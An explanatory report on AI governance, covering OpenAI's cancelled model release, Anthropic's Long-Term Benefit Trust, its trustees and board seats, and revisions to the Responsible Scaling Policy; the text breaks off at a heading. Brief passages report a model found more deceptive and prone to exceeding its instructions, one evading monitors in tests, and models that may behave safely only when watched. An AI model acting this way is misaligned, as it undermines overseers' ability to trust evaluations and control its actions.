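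The clearest refusal came later that month, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions in pursuit of a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

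The news came less than three weeks after Christiano joined the committee, but there is no evidence that he or the other members took part in the decision. Managers may have cancelled the release because the results were bad enough to persuade them. They may also have expected the committee to block it, in which case the committee influenced the decision without a vote. Outsiders could not tell these explanations apart. A release that managers wanted and the committee refused would be better evidence of the committee's power, but OpenAI has not disclosed one.

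## What power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have over its board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, so it formally has more control over the board than any investor. But under the terms of Anthropic's stock-market listing, the company's founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust if they act together.

### A stockholder with no money at stake

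Anthropic's 2021 investment agreements provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company tested and redesigned the idea with outside lawyers, who turned the planned committee into a trust.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their interests. Delaware permits such trusts by statute. The Trust's goal matches Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances its stockholders' returns against its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

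Because the trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, according to Morley and colleagues. If the trustees neglected the mission, the right to take them to court would belong to the company they are supposed to watch and to those stockholders. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public.

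Five voting trustees decide how to use the trust's Class T stock. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware institution, has narrow duties that keep the trust under Delaware law.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The requirement gives managers no veto, but trustees who want good relations with the company may avoid a candidate the chief executive dislikes.

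### From one director to four

Anthropic gave the trust its power over the board in stages. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It chose stages because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also argued that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

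The board later expanded to seven seats. Before the listing, according to loops, common stockholders elected two directors (the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei), investors with preferred stock elected one, and the trust controlled the other four seats.

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the charter a company files with the state, a simple majority of directors was not always enough. Certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either 61 per cent of the directors or the investors' director. The majority that Anthropic had promised the trust, three directors out of five, would have fallen just short at 60 per cent, as would four out of seven, at 57 per cent. Anthropic's September 2026 certificate no longer contained this rule, which made the trust's majority more useful, although loops suspected that a separate agreement still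 gave the investors' director some special powers.

Anthropic must also notify the trust in advance of some major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trust can block important decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported, but only indirectly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Class T stock generally carries no votes except on the trust's own directors. The advance notice gives the trustees time to try to stop a sale, which would require persuading those directors to vote against it or replacing them with people who would.

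The same limit applies to ordinary decisions about safety. Anthropic told investors that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can give advice and choose directors who take catastrophic risks seriously. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example that the trust could ensure the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully instead of trying to be first to market.

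### Changing the trust without its consent

The lawyers built in three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Without that limit, the trustees and the directors they had chosen could have rewritten the rules without the stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' agreement.

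Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", arguing that such a new structure was unlikely to be right at the first attempt. It said the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but when it announced the trust, it did not disclose how large that supermajority had to be.

The threshold, which became public later, was 75 per cent of the voting power from September 2023 until November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The calculation excluded non-voting preferred stock and Class T stock. Anthropic had promised that the thresholds would rise, which suggests that a stricter one followed.

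Stockholders could also have abolished the trust without reaching 75 per cent of all votes if majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock agreed, which could be much easier to obtain. Suppose the founders held 30 per cent of the votes, preferred investors 50 per cent and everyone else 20 per cent. Bare majorities of the founders' and investors' stock would add up to little more than 40 per cent of all votes. The investors could not have abolished the trust against the founders' wishes, even with everyone else's support, because together they would have had only 70 per cent. But the founders and investors could have done it together, even if every other stockholder objected.

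Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026 to prepare for the listing. It merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which did not affect their power. In the new certificate, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust. Turning Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops concluded that the override must now be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

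### What Anthropic disclosed when it went public

loops called on Anthropic in early October 2026 to publish both the trust agreement and a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust seemed to be a party. On 22 October Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits, which Rijo (2026) listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They included "the trust and founder agreements", so the central document about the trust became public about three years after Anthropic announced it.

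Rijo's list includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but not the voting agreement that loops had worried might commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way. Such agreements among a private company's investors usually end when the company goes public, so this one may no longer matter. But it could have influenced the choice of directors who are still on the board, and Anthropic is not known to have published it.

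The registration statement also set out a new structure with five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | None |
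| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The biggest change was Class F, whose single share lets the founders decide almost everything that stockholders vote on, including who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control. Anthropic cannot dilute that share by issuing more stock. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the founders would receive extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. According to figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, so their votes far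 exceed their financial stake.

The founders must use this power as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A stockholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Class T stock has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

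Popular AI notes that the founders' votes and the trust's right to choose directors are separate powers, which together determine every seat. If the trust fills its four seats, the founders can choose only the other three, so their 50.1 per cent doesn't give them control of the board. They can't vote out the trust's directors without cause. They also can't rewrite the certificate on their own, because under Delaware law the board must approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust would get a separate vote on any change that weakened Class T stock.

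Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company", a status that lets a company list on Nasdaq without a majority of independent directors. If Anthropic uses that exemption, the board's independence will depend mainly on whom the trust appoints.

#### The founders and employees together

Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That fits the description of Class E stock, which gives employees votes on a few protected matters and otherwise leaves stockholder decisions to others. If he is right, Anthropic has replaced an override that depended partly on outside investors with one that depends on people inside the company.

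That is better for anyone who feared that investors would abolish the trust to increase profits, but worse for oversight of management. The trust is supposed to hold Anthropic's leaders to the mission, but two of those leaders, the chief executive and the president, are among the holders of Class F, and the founders need the support of employees who ultimately work for those two. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so someone who leaves for another AI company over a safety dispute gives up this vote.

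If Anthropic's trust backed a dismissal like Altman's in 2023, a staff revolt like the one that helped restore him could give the founders a legal means of overruling the trust. But employees could also refuse to support the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated commitment to safety, and founders who wanted to weaken the trust would have to convince them that the change was justified.

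### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. At the time, the trust agreement was private, and outsiders did not know how large a supermajority of stockholders was needed to change or abolish the trust's powers. He was also unsure what it meant that stockholders could "enforce" the trust.

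The worry about enforcement now looks minor, because a right to sue trustees for breaking the trust's rules is different from a right to overrule their lawful decisions. The missing voting threshold was a better objection. The 75 per cent figure partly answered it, but outsiders could not judge how hard that would be to reach without knowing who held the votes. Anthropic's registration statement settled much of that by setting out each class's voting rights. Mowshowitz reads it as also confirming the substance of Stein-Perlman's fear, since a group of stockholders can still overrule the trustees.

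Other critics objected that the trust had made little use of its powers. At one point it had only three trustees and had elected one director, although it was entitled to elect three of the five. The right to choose most of the board gives managers little reason for caution if the trustees leave the seats empty. The trust has since filled more of them, which weakens this objection.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, has pointed out that directors elected by the trust owe legal duties to the company's stockholders, like any other director. These duties could discourage them from dismissing a successful chief executive over safety. But because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they can accept a financial loss for the sake of its mission.

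Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's 2022 offer because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors turn down such an offer if they believe the buyer would harm the public. However, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that experts thought Anthropic had left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The trust therefore contributes mainly by choosing directors who would put safety first.

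In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and said it expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range issues. It has never claimed that the trust would run the company. When the trust appointed a new member in 2026, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trustees, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. If the trustees can write freely, they could use the commentary to criticise a decision they were unable to prevent.

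The trust can replace most of the board, and public investors cannot stop it, so "powerless" is too strong. But Stein-Perlman's narrower point still holds, because there is no public example of the trust getting its way against the founders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

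The founders' new share has also changed what the trust is needed for. Anthropic originally justified the trust as a counterweight to stockholders. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic would probably spend its first years on the stock market burning billions of dollars and asking investors for patience. If those investors lose patience, the founders can now outvote them without the trust's help, so the trust matters most when the founders themselves want to take a risk that the trustees consider too great.

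## Who has left and joined Anthropic's trust and board?

Neil Buddy Shah is the only one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's five founding trustees still serving. Four people have joined since 2023, and one of them has left to become an Anthropic executive, so the trust now has four members and an empty seat. The trust has also elected four directors to Anthropic's board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026 and has no known successor.

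### The trustees

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | In office | – |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
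| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | "Concluded" her term |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | September 2023 | January 2026 | "Concluded" his term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | In office | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
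| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | 9 July 2026 | In office | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | 21 October 2026 | In office | – |

Matheny and Christiano both left because of other jobs. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. Matheny must have left before May 2025, so *Anthropic*, Pasricha's chart of the company's leadership, was out of date when it still listed him as a trustee that November. At some point before May, when the trust had elected only one director, its only three members were Shah, Bahl and Robinson.

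The reasons for the next two departures are less clear. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Trustees serve one-year terms, which Zinner reports they can renew without limit. The two may therefore have chosen to leave, or their colleagues may have decided not to keep them. Both praised Anthropic's commitment to safety as they left, and there is no sign of a dispute.

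Stubbs filled one of two open seats (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other had been open since Cuéllar left in August. It was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, according to Zinner, and nobody is known to have filled it since.

Trustees choose new colleagues by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs all joined when the trust had only three members, so two votes would have been enough to appoint each of them.

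Frazier also thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The concern about independence is weaker now that Shah is the only one of those trustees left. But Shah has been in office for every later appointment and has had a say in all of them.

### How often trustee seats stood empty

The trust had five trustees for only its first three months. For each period after that, the table shows the number of empty seats multiplied by the number of months.

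| Period ending | Trustees | Empty seats | Months | Empty seat-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2023 | 5 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Mid-April 2024 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Early June 2025 | 3 | 2 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| 21 January 2026 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 July 2026 | 3 | 2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 4 August 2026 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 21 October 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 December 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
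| **Total** | | | **38.6** | **57.5** |

Over 38.6 months, the trust's five seats were empty for a combined 57.5 of 193 seat-months, or about 30 per cent. The trust had only three members for more than half of that period.

The calculation puts Matheny's and Christiano's exits in the middle of the month. Each extra month that either man served would lower the result by only about half a percentage point. If both had stayed three months longer, the share would still be about 27 per cent. If Bahl and Robinson left before Anthropic announced their departures, the share would be slightly higher than 30 per cent.

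A three-member trust can still elect directors, and no decision is known to have failed for lack of a vote. The two empty seats mainly reduce the range of people who look at a problem. Trustees also have other jobs, so three of them have less time between them than five would to read Risk Reports and search for directors.

### The directors elected by the trust

| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
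|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head and co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | In office |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | In office |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician-scientist; head of the drug company Novartis | By 1 May 2026 | In office |

The other directors are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left the board when Kreps joined.

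Kreps announced his resignation on LinkedIn after two years on the board. loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest, which is plausible for the head of a software company, but Kreps is not known to have given that reason. Anthropic's *Announcements* listed no new director as of 10 November.

Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that the trust did. Narasimhan's appointment confirms this. Anthropic announced that his arrival gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board, which then had seven members, so the trust must have appointed four of them, including Liddell.

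The trust's appointees were a majority of sitting directors for at least two and a half weeks and at most about fifteen. Narasimhan joined after Liddell, who arrived in mid-February, and before 1 May, by which date a news site had copied *Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*. Kreps was still on the board on 18 May, according to *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's later version of the leadership chart, and he resigned before the end of the month.

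The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February. Its appointees have held a majority for only part of that time, with estimates ranging from about 6 per cent to just over a third. They made up two of five directors in late 2025, three of six after Liddell joined, four of seven in the spring, and three of six again after Kreps left.

In its registration statement, Anthropic told investors that the trust's directors would be a majority of the board's "authorized" members. The authorized number includes empty seats, so this claim is accurate even when the trust's appointees hold only half the votes.

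### The tied board

At least before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Even with these limits, that power meant an empty trust seat benefited management more than the absence of one vote would on its own.

Suppose Dario Amodei proposes raising a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy so that more models fall below it. The trust's directors all vote against the proposal, and the other three directors vote for it. On a full board, it fails by four votes to three. With Kreps's seat empty, the vote is tied at three to three, and Amodei can approve his own proposal. He would probably not have to stand aside, because proposing a policy isn't normally a conflict of interest.

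The vacancy would also protect him if the trust's directors wanted to dismiss him. He would have a conflict of interest and could not break the tie, but a tied motion fails, so he would keep his job. A full board could remove him by four votes to three.

If the charter Anthropic adopted for its listing dropped the tie-break, the trust's three directors could block a revision by voting against it, but they could not pass anything by themselves. Under Delaware's default quorum, they could also block a vote by staying away, but that would stop all the board's other work, so it is not a practical way to dispute a safety threshold.

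These examples assume that directors vote according to who elected them, but they have no duty to do so. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan may disagree with one another, and Razavi might side with them against the Amodeis. The trustees can also fill the empty seat, so managers who expect a close vote have to allow for a fourth director joining before it.

That threat becomes less credible the longer the seat stays empty. In October, loops urged the trust to fill it. Finding a director can take time, especially one without ties to Anthropic's many customers, suppliers and competitors. The trust was also two members short from August to October. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four board seats needs additional approval. If that is the empty seat, the trustees may not be able to fill it alone.

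### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar served on the trust for about six and a half months before he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work, international engagement and relations with governments. He took over while the company was dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

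The trust's independence rests largely on financial rules. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time, according to *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026). These rules cover what trustees own while they serve, but not what they might hope to earn from the company later. A trustee who wants an executive job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid annoying the people who could offer one.

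Cuéllar left the trust to take the job, so he must have discussed it while he was still a trustee. In January he had planned to return to Stanford University in the summer to run two programmes there, so his plans changed while he was on the trust. Before Bernanke joined, less than four weeks before Constantin reported the move, Cuéllar was one of three trustees. Anthropic has not disclosed when the job talks began or whether he stood aside from the trust's work during them.

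The change of plan also counts in his favour, because it suggests he did not join the trust to get a job at Anthropic. He gave up his seat rather than hold both roles, and he had a reputation to protect after a career as a judge and the head of a research institution. He could not have controlled the trust's decisions alone, and there is no evidence that he was lenient with the company.

Cuéllar's appointment may help the trust, because he knows what information trustees need and could argue for giving it to them. He also co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models, and that experience is useful to a company whose safety depends partly on what governments do. A rule against former trustees joining Anthropic would prevent appointments like his and might deter some good candidates from becoming trustees.

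A stronger concern is that the remaining trustees now know a seat on the trust can lead to a senior job at the company. As an employee, Cuéllar also qualifies for Class E stock, which, on Mowshowitz's reading, lets employees and the founders overrule the trust if they act together.

Anthropic mentioned no cooling-off period (a minimum gap between leaving the trust and joining the company), and no such rule is publicly known. A similar American rule, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A one-year ban modelled on this would have kept Cuéllar from joining Anthropic until August 2027.

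A milder rule could require trustees to tell their colleagues as soon as they start talking about a job, and to stand aside from decisions about the company until they leave or turn the job down. This would cover the most dangerous period while still allowing trustees to take jobs later. Without either rule, outsiders have to rely on Cuéllar's character. It may well deserve their trust, but relying on it is what Frazier called a gamble.

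Stubbs had a weaker tie to Anthropic. He had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped its members get access to models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The university announced that he was leaving this role on 1 October, less than three weeks before he joined the trust, though he stayed on a faculty committee on AI. His work was for Harvard, an Anthropic customer, and he does not stand to gain personally if Harvard uses Claude more.

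### What the trustees know

In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a trust with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic listed almost the same areas in its registration statement three years later, but the trust's membership had changed. The trust has had no specialist in AI safety research since Christiano left in April 2024.

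The founding group leaned towards AI safety and global health, although Matheny also had a background in security, having led the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The four newcomers came from security, law, economics and physics. In explaining the choices, Shah and the Amodeis mostly cited AI's effects on governments, economies and science. Those are sensible reasons for picking people to guide a large AI company, but they don't establish who on the trust can judge the quality of a safety test.

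As an alignment researcher, Christiano could have asked whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, or whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. An alignment researcher is less likely to know how a foreign intelligence service would steal the model, or whether a hospital could cope with an outbreak that the model helped to cause.

Shah's experience in global health is more useful for that last question. People who run health programmes also get used to asking whether an intervention worked or only seemed to, which is useful when judging claims about safeguards. He could not tell from that experience whether a test of a model's virology knowledge was too easy. The trust had two people from global health until Bahl left.

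Anthropic said the trustees chose Fontaine largely for his knowledge of security. He had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. He can judge which attackers Anthropic should worry about and how governments might react to a new model. But judging whether Anthropic's engineers have properly protected a model's weights from theft by a hostile state requires different knowledge.

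With Cuéllar gone, the trust no longer has a member whose career was mainly in law. A lawyer like Cuéllar can spot when a revised safety framework drops a promise, adds an exception that makes an old rule meaningless, or removes a duty by changing one verb. A lawyer can also establish what the company must do if a model crosses a threshold, but not whether the model has crossed it.

Bernanke has relevant experience as a regulator, though he may seem the furthest from the subject. Anthropic emphasised his understanding of how AI could affect workers and the economy. He also chaired the Federal Reserve, which had to decide whether banks understood their own risks and, under him in 2011, set out its idea of "effective challenge" to their models. He should know how a confident institution can persuade itself that its numbers are safe, but he would still need a specialist to explain what the numbers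 in a Risk Report measure.

Stubbs comes closest to a technical reviewer. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and Kahn reports that he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. An experimental physicist can ask how large the errors are, whether another team could repeat a result, and what the testers left out. Stubbs has recently written about the problem of reproducing research when an AI model gives different answers to the same question, a problem that also affects safety tests.

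Stubbs's training doesn't fully prepare him to assess tests of language models, which, unlike supernovae, may behave differently when they are being watched. Astra did so when OpenAI's testers told it to evade its monitors. Stubbs could see that the measurements in such a test were precise but might still need help to work out whether the model was hiding something.

The directors chosen by the trust fill few of these gaps. The trust chose Hastings for his leadership, his philanthropy and his interest in AI's effects on society. Liddell has worked in finance and was deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. Narasimhan has the most relevant background, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies have to show a regulator that a product is safe enough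 before they sell it, so he is likely to notice if Anthropic's evidence for releasing a model falls short of that standard. However, drug trials aren't designed to detect a product that behaves safely in order to pass, as an AI model might.

The trustees can call for outside reviews of Risk Reports instead of doing all this work themselves, and Stubbs should be good at recognising a careful review. Knowing when a report needs a review is harder, because its weakest test may look sound to someone outside the field. An alignment researcher could take the trust's fifth seat or Kreps's old place on the board.

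## What part did Anthropic's trust and board play in revising the Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic needs its board's approval to change the Responsible Scaling Policy. It must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but can go ahead even if the trustees object. There is no public sign that either body amended, delayed or refused any of the eight revisions since 2023. In that time, Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise and gave the trust more power over how the company assesses its models.

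### The rule for changing the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). Anthropic used the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4, and described its governance commitments as similar to those in earlier versions. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

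Consultation doesn't give the trustees a veto, and the policy doesn't specify how much notice they get, whether they see early drafts, or whether anyone must answer their objections. Elsewhere, the policy requires the trust's "explicit approval" for some Risk Reports. When Anthropic picks outside reviewers for these reports, it consults the board but must get the trust's approval.

The trustees can influence revisions indirectly through their power to elect and remove directors. The threat of removal might be credible over a complete rewrite of the policy, but few trustees would dismiss a director over a minor change, and most of the revisions have been relatively minor.

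The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually large role. The same person interprets the policy, approves decisions about models, receives complaints about breaches and can propose changing a rule that proves inconvenient. The board has some protection against this because it gets quarterly updates on possible breaches, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the officer. The policy doesn't give the trust either source of information.

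### Who was in office for each version

The table gives the number of trustees and trust-elected directors on the day each version took effect.

| Version | In force from | Main change | Trustees (of 5) | Trust-elected directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | 5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Ends board approval of tests in advance | 3 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the one for AI research | 3 | 1 |
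| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the insider threats that security must cover | 3 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to hold back without adequate safeguards | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research and the freedom to pause | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the trust new powers over Risk Reports | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | 3 | 3 or 4 |
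| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research again | 3 | 3 |

Some of the director counts are uncertain because the exact dates of Vas Narasimhan's arrival and Jay Kreps's departure are not public. No version of the RSP after 3.4 had appeared by early December. Anthropic plans a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), but it may be a proposal for governments rather than a change to the RSP.

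All eight revisions took effect when the trust had three members. The count is least certain for version 3.4, because Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment the following day and he may have seen a draft.

The timing of the revisions is poor evidence that Anthropic waited for the trust to be short of members. All eight came when the trust had three members, which was the case for about 56 per cent of the time from September 2023 to December 2026. Eight dates picked at random would all fall in those months only about 1 per cent of the time. But the dates weren't independent, because three of the revisions fell within one stretch of 14 months and the other five within one of less than six months, four of them follow-ups to version 3.0. Two independent clusters would both fall in such stretches about a third of the time.

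The trustees also discuss a version before the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 came into force 34 days after Anthropic announced that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had left the trust and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined. A rewrite of that size probably took months, so the trust may have discussed it when it still had four members, including Bahl and Robinson. If so, two of the trustees who discussed it had left by the time it took effect, and Cuéllar, one of the three then in office, had served for about five weeks.

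### Version 2.0 and the board's approval of tests

Under version 1.0, Anthropic specified in advance how it would test for dangerous capabilities, and the board approved those tests. Version 2.0 instead required staff to make a written case that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

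This is a sensible argument about testing. A board that meets every few months can't keep up when a good test may be obsolete by the next meeting, and few directors could have judged the tests anyway. But advance approval makes staff choose a test before they know the result, which is useful whether or not the directors are experts. Suppose a model does badly on nine tests of weapons knowledge and alarmingly well on a tenth. If the board has already approved the tenth test, the result counts. Under version 2.0, staff could write a case that the other nine were more informative. They might be right, but the directors would then be judging the staff's argument instead of the test result.

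Anthropic also disclosed that it hadn't fully followed the old rules in its first year under the policy. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company had also replaced the tasks specified for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Under one reading of the policy, this required a formal revision first, so the change went ahead without the board approval it needed. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk and thought the new tasks were better. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

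Version 2.0 loosened the policy in other ways. It doubled the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, and removed a requirement for a fixed safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the next threshold. It also widened an exception for competition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that version 1.0 let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 let Anthropic relax them if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

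The directors gave up a decision they were poorly equipped to make. In return, decision-makers got two new documents, a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report, which gathered the evidence about a model in one place, so the directors had better material to read.

### The two small revisions of 2025

In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current level. The company found this too rigid because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct steps. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

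Version 2.2 changed only a footnote about which potential model thieves the ASL-3 security standard covers. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards Anthropic requires for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4.

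Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that anyone could copy than through theft. It said employees added little to this risk because few of them could steal a model. That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the standard days before it had to meet it, and should have expected someone to ask whether it could have met the old one. Three trustees and a board with one trust-elected director were in a position to ask. No trustee or director has publicly described the consultation, and Anthropic's changelog records the reason for the change but not who questioned it.

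### Version 3.0 and the promise to hold back

Until February 2026, the RSP publicly committed Anthropic to training and deploying potentially catastrophic models only if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards could not do so. Version 3.0 removed the commitment.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But the policy now recommends that the industry protect model weights from theft by hostile states, which Anthropic can't promise to do by itself. If a highly capable model lacks a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay it if the company has a clear lead over competitors, or if all its relevant competitors can make such a case for their models.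 The policy gives neither the board nor the trust a role in deciding whether these conditions apply.

#### Anthropic's reasons

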